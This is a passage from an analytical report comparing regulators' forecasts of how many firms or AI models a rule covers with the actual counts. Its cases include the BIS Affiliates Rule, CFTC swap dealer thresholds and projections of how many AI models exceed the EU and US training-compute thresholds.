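The stated total is five lower than the sum of its parts. The difference hardly matters for planning, but BIS did not show how it arrived at any of the parts, so a reader can check only the addition. The 2021 forecast was weak in places, but BIS published the steps behind it.

BIS estimated that an appeal would take 15 hours and an application 29.4 minutes, so the 35 appeals would take companies 525 hours a year and the 245 applications about 120. The forecast burden therefore depends mostly on how many affiliates would appeal to BIS to exclude them, which BIS could hardly estimate without knowing how many affiliates there were.

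### More than 20,000 affiliates, or 245 applications

The best-known outside count came from WireScreen, a company that sells ownership data. In October 2025 it announced that it had identified more than 20,000 Chinese entities covered by the rule, more than 15 times the roughly 1,300 China-related parties on the Entity List (WireScreen, 2025). Like IAPP, WireScreen had a commercial interest in a high number.

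The 20,000 also include companies that had closed or lost their registration. Compliance teams can use these records to trace past ownership, but a closed company can't buy American goods. WireScreen did not say how many of the 20,000 were active. It found that only about a third of companies on the Entity List had an active subsidiary above the 50% threshold, so the active total must depend heavily on the larger corporate groups. Huawei alone had 131 majority-owned subsidiaries outside the restrictions in the summer of 2025, according to WireScreen data in The Wire China.

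WireScreen's count, however, covers only Chinese entities. Kharon, which also analyses corporate ownership, found that most of the majority-owned subsidiaries were in Russia and China, but hundreds more were in places such as the EU, the UK, Singapore and Japan. The Sun Malaysia reported that Kharon expected the rule to affect thousands of subsidiaries worldwide. That figure is less precise than WireScreen's and probably lower, and the two companies may have counted differently.

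BIS forecast about one licence application for every 80 affiliates that WireScreen counted. This ratio does not show that the forecast was too low, because the rule could cover 20,000 companies and still produce 245 applications. Many of the affiliates are closed, and many others presumably buy nothing that comes under American export rules. Exporters may also drop an affiliate as a customer when they learn that BIS would probably refuse a licence. The forecast of appeals seems less reliable. If only 1% of 20,000 affiliates asked for an exclusion, BIS would receive 200 requests, nearly six times as many as it expected.

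Neither figure counts the exporters that have to check their customers, though these checks may be the rule's largest effect on American firms. Exporters could previously check a customer's name against the government's screening list. BIS acknowledged that this list would no longer be complete, and that exporters would have an "affirmative duty" to find out who owned the other parties to a sale. An exporter that sells to a covered company without a licence can be liable even if it did not know about the ownership. Freight forwarders and banks may have duties as well.

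BIS expected the extra work to be modest because companies should already be checking ownership under a similar 50% rule that the Treasury applies to its sanctions. This is reasonable for a large bank or a multinational with an established screening system, although even these firms would have to search for a new set of owners because the Treasury's list and the Entity List name different parties. A small manufacturer that had only ever checked names would have to check ownership for the first time. BIS did not estimate how many exporters were in each position. It classified the rule as not "significant" for White House review, though it had classified the intrusion software rule, with its 170 applications, as significant.

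The rule also gives exporters a reason to file precautionary applications. If an exporter knows that a customer has a listed owner but cannot establish how large the stake is, it must resolve the question, find an exception or apply for a licence. When BIS finds that listed parties own less than half, it returns the application and notes that the exporter did not need a licence, which creates a record of precautionary filings so clear that regulators rarely get one like it. But exporters that apply have to wait for an answer before they can ship, unlike firms that pre-registered under REACH, so some will prefer to find another customer.

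Ownership can also change in response to the rule. Listed parents could bunch just below the 50% threshold by cutting their stakes to 49%. BIS kept the power to list the companies they part-own individually, told exporters to treat a significant minority stake as a warning sign, and asked for comments on whether the threshold should be lower. A count based on current shareholder records would therefore miss later stake sales and any companies that BIS added by name.

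### Six weeks in force

The Affiliates Rule applied from 29 September 2025 until BIS suspended it on 10 November, after a meeting between President Trump and President Xi, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). The suspension runs until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

At the forecast rate of 245 a year, BIS should have received about 28 applications in those six weeks. It should be able to count the actual number, because applicants had to write "Affiliates rule" in a particular box on the form. BIS has not released a count, and even the true number would be a poor test of the forecast, because a temporary licence covered some sales, exporters were still working out which customers the rule affected, and, as ArentFox Schiff noted, the federal government had shut down.

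BIS has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). As of early December 2026, exporters do not need a licence merely because listed parties own half of a customer. BIS did not consider the public comments on the original rule for the extension, but said it would in later rulemaking. Unless BIS acts again before 10 January, the rule will take effect again with its forecast of 245 applications unchanged.

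## Thresholds meant to catch only the largest firms

Nobody had a complete list of the companies the Affiliates Rule covered. Other rules target a few dozen large firms, most of which the regulator could name in advance. Frontier AI rules are of this kind, so it matters whether regulators' forecasts are more accurate for such rules. The best-documented case is the American register of swap dealers. The regulator forecast about 125 registrants, and about 100 registered.

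### What makes a firm a swap dealer

A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments, such as interest at a fixed rate for interest at a rate that moves with the market. They calculate the payments on a notional amount, which usually doesn't change hands. If a company swaps the interest on a $100 million loan, the notional amount is $100 million, though the payments may come to a few million a year. Dealers, mostly banks, offer swaps to customers as a business.

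After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required swap dealers to register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates most of the swaps market. Congress told the CFTC to exempt firms that do only a minimal amount of dealing, but let regulators set the limit. *CFTC Raises Swap Dealer Threshold* (Flanagan, 2012) reports that the 2010 proposal set the limit at $100 million a year. The final rule of 2012 set it at $3 billion, with a temporary limit of $8 billion that was due to end in December 2017.

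The regulators chose $3 billion because it was about 0.001% of the estimated American swap market, according to the CFTC's *De Minimis Exception to the Swap Dealer Definition* (2018). That implies a market of roughly $300 trillion, but it doesn't show how many firms were above the threshold.

A firm adds up the notional amount of its swap dealing over the preceding 12 months. It can leave out several kinds of swap, including swaps with its own affiliates, swaps that hedge physical goods and swaps that a bank sells to a borrower in connection with a loan. It must include the dealing of any unregistered affiliates. The CFTC's staff gave the example of four affiliates with $2 billion, $3 billion, $7 billion and $10 billion of dealing. Only the largest exceeds the $8 billion threshold alone, but the other three total $12 billion, so the one with $7 billion must register too.

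### About 125 expected, about 100 registered

In 2012, the CFTC forecast that about 125 entities would register, according to WilmerHale's *The SEC and CFTC Issue Joint Rules Further Defining Swap Dealers*. Regulation Tomorrow's *CFTC staff publishes report on de minimis threshold for swap dealer registration* (2015) reports that about 104 swap dealers had registered by late 2015. There were 100 at the end of 2017. The accuracy ratio was therefore 0.83 in 2015 and 0.80 in 2017.

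Both ratios are slightly unfair to the CFTC. The forecast of 125 also included "major swap participants", firms with large swap positions that are not dealers, while the later counts cover only dealers. And if the CFTC assumed the permanent $3 billion threshold, its forecast can't be checked against the register, because the $8 billion threshold stayed in force throughout.

Even so, 0.8 is much closer than most of the forecasts for larger populations. It helped the CFTC that most swap dealers are big banks, and there was little doubt about the very biggest. In the *Swap Dealer De Minimis Exception Preliminary Report* (2015), the agency's staff sorted by total assets the banking groups that traded interest rate swaps and credit default swaps (which pay out if a borrower defaults). Their figures are grouped here into three bands.

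| Total assets of the banking group | Groups trading | Groups with a registered dealer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $1 trillion | 19 | 18 | 95% |
| $300 billion to $1 trillion | 34 | 23 | 68% |
| Under $300 billion | 52 | 5 | 10% |

A forecaster who knew only each bank's size would have made few mistakes at the top or bottom of this list. The 34 groups in the middle were easy to identify, but the forecaster would have had to guess how much dealing each one did, because size was a poor guide. One group with between $300 billion and $500 billion in assets made more than 35,000 of these trades in a year, over eight times the average for its band.

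### Using trading data to test other thresholds

The regulators had little data on the market when they set the threshold in 2012, so they ordered a staff study once firms had begun reporting their swaps to central databases. For the 2015 report, staff had 67 million transaction records from one year, some with up to 1,000 fields. But no field showed whether a firm was dealing, hedging or investing, and only dealing counts towards the threshold.

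Staff had to infer dealing from the type of firm. They started with every entity whose interest rate and credit default swaps exceeded a given amount, then removed investment funds, insurers, cooperatives and others that seldom deal. They left out trades between two non-American parties, which mostly don't count toward the threshold, and then added up the swaps of affiliated firms.

| Entities remaining | Above $3 billion | Above $8 billion |
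|---|---|---|
| All entities | 1,222 | 707 |
| Without funds, insurers, cooperatives and similar | 226 | 138 |
| Without trades between two non-American parties | 207 | 123 |
| After adding up affiliates | 212 | 129 |

Filtering by type of firm affects the estimate far more than any other step. Staff removed 569 entities this way, four-fifths of those above $8 billion. If they had wrongly removed 5% of those 569, the estimate would be about 28 too low.

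The records were also poor. About 14% of the interest rate and credit default swaps lacked a valid identifier for at least one party, and these made up 23% of the notional amount. A dealer with many such trades would look smaller than it was. Other errors made dealers look bigger, because a swap that passed through a clearing house could appear in the data as three swaps. For currency, equity and commodity swaps, staff couldn't calculate reliable notional amounts. Firms inconsistently reported commodity quantities in barrels, bushels or megawatt hours, and often left out the price.

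Staff estimated that there would be 129 dealers at the $8 billion threshold, when about 104 were registered. They expected their estimate to be too high because they could not exclude hedging. The more important result for policy was that up to 83 more firms might have to register if the threshold fell to $3 billion as planned. The final version of the study, in August 2016, put that number at about 84, according to Mondaq's *CFTC Releases Its Final Staff Report on the Swap Dealer De Minimis*.

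### From 83 extra dealers to 13

In June 2018 the CFTC published a new estimate based on 2017 trades. By then the data were good enough to include currency and equity swaps. Staff also classified firms more carefully and counted a firm as a likely dealer only if it had traded with at least ten unrelated parties. On these assumptions, they estimated that a $3 billion threshold would add 13 dealers.

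| Threshold | Dealers, 2015 estimate | Dealers, 2018 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | 212 | 121 |
| $8 billion | 129 | 108 |
| $20 billion | 99 | 93 |
| $50 billion | 70 | 81 |
| $100 billion | 56 | 72 |

The two estimates are close at the $20 billion threshold but differ more above and below it. At higher thresholds the 2018 figures are larger, probably because currency and equity swaps pushed more big banks past those thresholds. At $3 billion the 2018 figure is much smaller. The ten-party rule is the most likely reason, since a firm that has modest volumes and hedges its own risks tends to trade with only a few banks.

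The estimates of the total number of dealers at $3 billion differ by a factor of 1.75, while the estimates of how many dealers the lower threshold would add differ by a factor of more than six. The number added is the difference between two totals, each of which may be off by about 20. An error of that size is tolerable in a total of 129, but it is larger than the difference of 13.

The 2018 method was less accurate than its totals suggest. Staff used it to identify 108 likely dealers at $8 billion, when 100 had registered, a ratio of 0.93. Only 83% of registered dealers had ten or more trading partners, so at most 83 of them can be among the 108. At least 25 of the 108 firms were therefore not registered, and the estimate missed at least 17 registered dealers.

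The CFTC explained errors in both directions. Some firms were over $8 billion only because of swaps that don't count as dealing. Some registered dealers traded mainly commodity swaps, which the estimate left out, and others had fallen below $8 billion but stayed on the register. As with the substances that firms told ECHA they would register, the predicted total was much more accurate than the predicted list of names.

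Commodity swaps remained the largest gap. Staff still could not calculate their notional amounts, so they counted trading partners instead and found 86 possible dealers with ten or more. Of these, 42 had not registered, about three times the number of extra dealers (13). Nobody could tell how many of the 42 were above any given threshold.

### Why the threshold stayed at $8 billion

The CFTC twice postponed lowering its de minimis threshold from $8 billion to $3 billion. Its *Order Establishing De Minimis Threshold Phase-In Termination Date* (2016) granted the first delay, partly because the agency could not determine from the data how a different threshold would change the share of swaps under regulation. In November 2018 the CFTC made the $8 billion threshold permanent.

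The CFTC's main argument was that the registered dealers already took part in nearly all trading. In 2017 at least one of them was a party to about 98% of swaps and, excluding commodity swaps, to 99.9% by notional amount. The 13 extra dealers would have brought in another $19 billion of trading in a $221 trillion market. The CFTC also expected some small dealers to cut back or quit to avoid registering, which would leave their customers with fewer firms to trade with. If so, fewer than 13 more dealers would have registered.

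Firms may also have to pay to find out whether they must register. The CFTC estimated that if the threshold fell to $3 billion, 22 unregistered firms would have to analyse their trading, at an average cost of $79,000 each. More firms would have paid for the analysis than would have had to register.

Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that even large amounts look negligible as percentages of such a huge market. With a $3 billion threshold, another 680 customers would have traded with at least one regulated dealer. Better Markets also criticized the ten-party rule, since a firm that stands ready to trade with nine customers may well be a dealer. Six senators pointed to commodity swaps, where registered dealers took part in only 86% of trades. The CFTC replied that the share of the market was more relevant than the absolute amount, and that commodity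 swaps were the smallest of the five swap classes.

The commissioners disagreed about how much the evidence had settled. In *Statement of Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo Swap Dealer De Minimis Exception Preliminary* (2015), Giancarlo said the first staff report confirmed that both $8 billion and $3 billion were "completely arbitrary". In *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding the De Minimis Exception* (2018), issued when Giancarlo was chairman, Berkovitz supported $8 billion as the product of extensive data analysis.

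The data support a threshold of $8 billion rather than $3 billion, at least outside commodities, but they are a much weaker argument for $8 billion in particular. By the CFTC's figures, a $100 billion threshold would have cut the number of likely dealers by a third, from 108 to 72, but their share of notional trading only from 99.95% to 99.88%. The clearest loss would have been to customers, since the share who traded with at least one likely dealer would have fallen from 89% to 81%. When a few firms do almost all the business, a forecast can be badly wrong about the number of firms a rule will cover and still be right about how much of the market it will cover.

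### Platforms that the European Commission designates

Two EU laws on online platforms aim at an even smaller group. The Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act uses turnover, market value and user numbers to identify "gatekeepers", companies that other businesses depend on to reach their customers. In 2023, the European Commission made its first designations, naming 19 services under the Digital Services Act and six companies under the Digital Markets Act.

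Platforms supply their own user counts, and "user" is harder to define than turnover. An online shop that sells its own goods alongside those of other traders must decide whether to count visitors who looked only at its own goods. For a platform with close to 45 million users, that choice can determine whether the law's heaviest duties apply.

Crossing a threshold also doesn't put a company on the list automatically. The Commission has to designate it and can later remove the designation, as it can with AI models under the AI Act. Precautionary filings therefore can't inflate this kind of list, but forecasting its length requires predicting the Commission's decisions as well as the platforms' figures.

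### Missing by five

Small counts are almost bound to have small absolute errors. The more useful comparison is with the relative error, which the accuracy ratio measures.

| Forecast | Expected | Actual | Missed by | Accuracy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations with a data protection officer | 38,600 | 500,000 | 461,400 | 13 |
| REACH dossiers for the 2018 deadline | 50,000 | 33,363 | 16,637 | 0.67 |
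| Companies reporting on conflict minerals | 5,994 | 1,321 | 4,673 | 0.22 |
| Swap dealers, late 2015 | 125 | 104 | 21 | 0.83 |

The swap dealer forecast was the best of the four on both measures. This is only one case, but the small number of candidates may explain the result. With a hundred or so, a regulator can look at each one, and a mistake about one bank need not be repeated for the rest. The large forecasts failed because a single wrong assumption, such as the SEC's use of industry codes, applied to thousands of firms at once.

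Forecasts for small populations have a different problem, chance error, which better research can reduce but seldom remove. Suppose ten firms each have an even chance of crossing a threshold, independently of one another. The best forecast is five, but the typical error (the standard deviation) is about 1.6 firms, or 32% of the forecast. With 10,000 such firms, the typical error is 50 in 5,000, or 1%, because chance errors largely cancel out. In a small population, a single firm's decision can noticeably change the ratio. For example, one more gatekeeper in 2023 would have raised the count by 17%.

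Regulators therefore forecast small counts more accurately in absolute terms, and for swap dealers in relative terms too, but relative accuracy depends on how many firms are close to the threshold. The CFTC was off by 21 firms, but the actual count was still within a fifth of its forecast because dozens of big banks were certain to register. A regulator that expects ten firms and gets 15 is off by only five, but the actual count is 1.5 times its forecast, a larger relative error than the CFTC's.

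## Compute thresholds: how many AI models exceed a fixed number

Lawmakers meant the strictest AI rules for a few very large models. Negotiators agreed on the EU's AI Act in December 2023, and Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, lists four models from that year above the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. By mid-2025, shortly before the duties for such models began to apply, Epoch's count had reached 33, as developers trained larger models and the threshold stayed the same.

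### Why regulators chose training compute

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations that developers run to train it.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the European Commission's research service, gives four reasons for using compute thresholds. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. Developers can calculate the figure before training starts, so a regulator can learn about a model before anyone uses it. Cloud providers and other outsiders can partly check the figure without seeing the model's design. And because compute is expensive, a high threshold spares small developers. The experts concede that the link with capability has weakened, since developers now improve finished models with fairly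 cheap extra training, but they know of no better measure available before release.

There are two ways to calculate it. The first uses the size of the model and of its training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model learns, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to process the token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Total training compute is therefore about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, this formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25.

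The second method multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on two language models, applies it to each stage of training. In one short stage, 16 chips ran for 10,674 seconds at 30% of a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second, which comes to 1.15 × 10^20 FLOP. The larger model took about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP across all stages. According to Erben and colleagues, the two methods differ by at most a factor of two.

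A developer can tell whether its model exceeds a fixed compute threshold much more easily than a dentist can tell whether the practice processes data on a "large scale". Regulators have less information than developers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the existing thresholds rely on figures that developers report themselves.

| Threshold | Rule | What it triggers | Status |
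|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | European Commission guidelines | Indicates that a model is "general-purpose", which brings basic duties | In force |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk, which brings further duties | In force |
| 10^26 FLOP | US Executive Order 14110 and the reporting rule that BIS proposed under it | Reports to the government | Order revoked, rule never finalised |
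| 10^26 FLOP | US AI Diffusion rule | Export controls on the weights of closed models | BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it |

The American order also set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. BIS planned to cover these models in a separate survey.

### Zero to 15 companies, and a handful

When BIS proposed its reporting rule in September 2024, it estimated that "between zero and 15" companies were above the thresholds (Federal Register, 2024).

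That range covered two groups, because a company would have had to report if it either trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or had a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second with very fast connections between the machines. A cloud company could own such a cluster without ever training a large model. The cluster would need between 50,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, depending on the precision of the arithmetic, and at full speed it would reach 10^26 operations in less than 12 days.

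The range is surprisingly wide, given that BIS had already identified the likely companies and sent them a mandatory survey in January 2024. The low end is zero because, as BIS noted, the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". But the rule would also have covered companies that planned a training run above the threshold within the next six months. Grok-3, the first model that Epoch puts above 10^26 FLOP, came out five months after the proposal, so its developer, xAI, would probably have had to report almost immediately.

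BIS's paperwork estimate also implies that the agency expected the rule to cover at least one company, though it didn't say how many. BIS forecast 5,000 hours of work a year across all respondents. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or a little over 80 hours per quarterly report.

The number of companies filing would also have differed from the number above the thresholds. After reporting once, a company would have had to confirm for the next seven quarters that it had nothing new to report, so a developer that trained a single large model would have kept filing for almost two more years.

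BIS expected the number of covered companies to grow. It added that the Commerce Department would update the thresholds, which might limit the growth, but it did not forecast how much the number would grow or how the thresholds would change. President Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025 and BIS never finalised the rule, so nobody will learn how many companies would have reported.

The European Commission was even less specific. In the spring 2025 version of its Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, it wrote that "a handful of companies" were developing models with systemic risk, "although this may change in the future". Epoch's list from mid-2025 contains models from 12 developers, which is more than "a handful" usually means. The Commission may still have been right about the companies covered by EU law, since some of the 12, such as Saudi Aramco, may not offer their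 models in Europe.

Both agencies described the market at the time, although the rules were supposed to last for years. They also counted companies, whereas the two detailed research forecasts are of the number of models.

### Dividing up the world's compute

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) starts with the total computing power that AI will use and works down to individual models.

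Kumar and Manning first estimate how fast total compute will grow. In Epoch's data, training compute grew 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023. Another researcher had forecast growth of 3.4-fold a year for all AI work, including running finished models. Kumar and Manning weight the lower figure three times as heavily, a choice they call subjective, and get 4.1-fold a year.

Next they assume that 40% of the total in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, goes into training models that developers release. The rest goes to experiments and to running models for users.

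Kumar and Manning then divide each year's training compute among models by size. They assume that the year's largest model takes between 5% and 50% of it. GPT-3 took 46% in 2020, and the largest model of 2022 took 15%. Models within a factor of ten of the largest get about 90% of the compute, those in the next band down get about 9%, and so on. The program fills each band with randomly chosen models until it has used up the band's compute. They ran it 1,000 times.

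The count depends heavily on the largest model's share of training compute. In an invented example, developers use 10^27 FLOP for training in a year, and the largest model takes 20%, or 2 × 10^26. Models in the top band, from 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, use 9 × 10^26 FLOP in total. If they average 8 × 10^25 each, the band contains about 11 models. If the largest model takes only 5%, every size in the band is a quarter as large, and the same compute covers 45 models. Nobody knows in advance whether developers will concentrate their compute in one very large model or divide it among several smaller ones.

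The table gives the median forecast for the total released by the end of each year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Each year adds more models than the year before. The median forecast adds 22 models above 10^25 in 2025 and 48 in 2028.

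Kumar and Manning checked the method by estimating counts for 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the 90% interval. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023, which included the years they were testing. Also, in four of the 12 comparisons with fixed thresholds, both the count and the whole interval were zero. Some of the other intervals were very wide. For models above 10^23 in 2023, the interval ran from 36 to 128, and the actual number was 54.

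The growth rate may also be too high for the later years. The 3.4-fold figure combines 2.25-fold annual growth in available computing power with 1.5-fold annual growth in the share used for AI work. The growth in computing power has held up well so far. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But the share used for AI can't keep growing by half every year, because a share that started at 20% would reach 100% in four years.

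The estimates could instead be too low, because the data come from Epoch's list of "notable" models, which leaves out many that are neither famous nor expensive. Kumar and Manning therefore regard their medians as closer to a minimum. They also stress that they were not forecasting how many models the AI Act would cover. Some developers will not release their models in Europe, video generators may not count as general-purpose, and companies that modify someone else's model may acquire duties of their own.

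### Starting from the largest training run

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) appeared five weeks later. It builds up the count from the largest training run of each year, using six inputs:

- the cost of the hardware for the largest run
- how much computing power a dollar buys
- how long the run lasts
- how many notable models developers release each year
- how many of them use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run
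- how compute has historically varied among models

The first three give the size of the largest run. Epoch starts with about $3 billion of hardware in early 2025. At roughly $36,000 per H100 chip, including servers and networking, that buys about 83,000 chips. If the chips run at 40% of peak speed for 100 days, they perform about 2.9 × 10^26 operations, reasonably close to Epoch's estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok-3.

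The other three inputs determine how many models are close in size to the largest one and how many are much smaller. Epoch takes the historical distribution of model sizes relative to the largest run and adjusts it to give the expected number of models close to the largest. It then samples that year's models from the adjusted distribution and counts those above the threshold.

Epoch varied three of the inputs to produce a median scenario and two extremes. It asked 13 of its staff to forecast two of these inputs, and chose scenarios that roughly matched their answers.

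| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest run in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, models near the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

For the first few years, the forecast is most sensitive to how many models come close to the largest one in training compute. The 10^26 FLOP threshold is then near the compute used for the largest models, so a few developers can change the count substantially by training slightly larger or smaller models. By 2030 the largest models are far above the threshold, and the total number of models matters more. The pattern was the same in the swap dealer register, where mid-sized banks were the hardest to predict.

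Epoch tested a simplified version of its method on years it had not used. With data up to 2022, the forecast of new models in 2024 was off by an average of five models across four thresholds, and with data up to 2019, it was off by 8.5. Developers released about two dozen models above 10^25 in 2024. Epoch's test is fairer than Kumar and Manning's, though the simplified version extrapolated compute directly instead of calculating it from spending and hardware.

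The two forecasts are close for the end of 2026, with medians of 24 and about 30 models above 10^26, but for the end of 2027 the medians are 47 and about 80. The early agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both forecasts use Epoch's list of notable models and any error in that list would affect both.

A third forecast, by Erben and colleagues, is much looser. They warned that hundreds of models might exceed 10^25 by 2026 on aggressive projections, whereas Kumar and Manning's upper figure for the end of that year is 119. The caption of Erben and colleagues' chart gives a range of 25 to 2,007 models, but 2,007 is probably a misprint, since they write only of hundreds in the text.

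### How quickly a fixed threshold drifts

Both research forecasts rise steeply because of threshold drift. If the largest training run grows by a factor *g* each year, the time it takes to grow tenfold is:

months = 12 × ln 10 ÷ ln *g*

In Epoch AI's median scenario, compute grows 4.6-fold a year, so a tenfold increase takes 18 months. Changing the rate slightly doesn't change this much. Epoch has since estimated growth for frontier language models at about fivefold a year, with a range of fourfold to sixfold, so a tenfold increase would take between 15 and 20 months.

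Suppose a regulator sets the threshold at the compute used in the largest training run so far, so that only a new record would exceed it. After 18 months the largest run is ten times the threshold, and the rule covers every new model trained with more than a tenth of that run's compute. After three years it covers every new model with more than a hundredth of the largest run's compute. A run at the threshold also gets cheaper. Epoch expects a dollar of hardware to deliver about 30% more computing power each year, so after three years the same run would need less than half the spending on chips.

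GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25. Less than two years later, Grok-3 used about 22 times as much compute, which is fivefold growth a year.

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP, because 10^25 would cover too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts are 77 models above 10^25 at the end of 2026 and 81 above 10^26 at the end of 2028, so the higher threshold would delay the growth in the number of covered models by about two years. Regulators can keep raising the threshold or define it relative to the largest training run.

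A fixed threshold that captures more models over time may still capture the right ones, because developers keep getting more capability from the same compute. Epoch cites estimates of this progress ranging from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. Even at the lowest rate, 10^25 FLOP in 2026 would achieve what took nearly six times as much in 2023. A model just above the EU threshold today may be well behind the frontier and still be more capable than GPT-4 was when it alarmed lawmakers. The extra models belong under the rule if its purpose is to watch every model above some level of danger, but not if its purpose is to watch only the leading ones.

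The drift may also have slowed. Epoch's summary of its findings, which links to survey data from July 2026, still lists Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 4.6-fold annual growth, the largest run a year later should have been above 2 × 10^27 FLOP. But developers disclose so little that there may well have been larger runs that Epoch could not estimate.

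There is some evidence, however, that developers changed course. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that, according to Epoch, GPT-5 used less compute than its predecessor in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. If OpenAI had continued its earlier pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP. Developers can instead use more compute in later training, or let a finished model work longer on each answer. Later training counts towards the EU threshold, but work on answers does not. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts or reasons at length. A developer that did this to stay below a threshold would be bunching, but it would also have good commercial reasons to do so.

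### Counting models when developers disclose little

Forecasters have no reliable count of the AI models above a compute threshold to check their work against. Many developers do not publish their training compute, so Epoch has to estimate it.

Of the 33 models on Epoch's mid-2025 list, eight have no numerical compute estimate. Epoch included them because they performed well and their developers had enough chips. It labels only nine of the other 25 estimates as high-precision. Epoch also found 22 models that it thought were probably below 10^25 FLOP but could not rule out. If all 22 were above the threshold, the count would be 55, two-thirds higher.

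When a developer reveals too little to calculate a model's compute directly, Epoch often estimates it from the compute other models needed to get similar test scores. Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, was 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have put it above the EU threshold. The true figure was 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

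At 4.6-fold growth a year, an error of 2.2 times is equivalent to about six months of progress at the frontier. An error of that size matters because many models are close to the threshold. Eleven of the 25 numerical estimates are between 1.0 and 2.1 × 10^25, and most of the 22 uncertain models are presumably just below the threshold. One of the eleven, Inflection-2.5, is on the list even though its developer reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 by Epoch's estimate of GPT-4. Epoch assumed that Inflection-2.5 had used at least 10^25 because it outperformed an earlier model that had.

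Errors can be much larger in Epoch AI's wider database. Epoch considers its "confident" records accurate within a factor of 3, "likely" ones within a factor of 10 and "speculative" ones within a factor of 30. A model with a speculative estimate of 10^26 FLOP could have used anywhere from 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27, so it might be below the EU threshold or far above the American one.

The total also depends on what counts as one model. Epoch counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as a single model, because the developer made R1 by training V3 further. A regulator that counted each released version separately would reach a higher total from the same training runs.

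### A provisional score

Kumar and Manning's forecast for the 10^25 threshold looks accurate so far. The midpoint between their medians for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 is 34 models, and Epoch counted 33 in mid-2025, an accuracy ratio of 0.97. But Epoch had already counted about 30 when Kumar and Manning published in April, so they only had to predict the next few.

Epoch forecasts about 30 models above 10^26 at the start of 2027. In November 2026 its page still showed the mid-2025 list, on which only two models, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10^26. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative, with a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the model may be below the threshold. Adding Grok 4 brings the total to three.

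| Count of models above 10^26 FLOP | Models | Ratio to the median forecast of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Known estimates, including Grok 4 | 3 | 0.10 |
| The same, if all eight models without estimates were also above | 11 | 0.37 |

These ratios are minimums, because the count omits nearly every model developers released in the 18 months before the forecast's date. For the count to rise from three to 30 in that time, developers would have had to release one or two models a month above 10^26. They announced about two a month above 10^25 in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. Both the median forecast and the conservative one of about 10 are therefore plausible.

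Article 52 of the AI Act provides for a better test by requiring the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold. They know how many chips they used and for how long, so the list avoids most of the guesswork in Epoch's. It would still not cover the same models as the research forecasts, because it is limited to models on the EU market and can include models below the threshold that the Commission designates.

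### The lower EU threshold

Much less is known about models above 10^23 FLOP. Their developers have lighter duties under the AI Act. They must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models.

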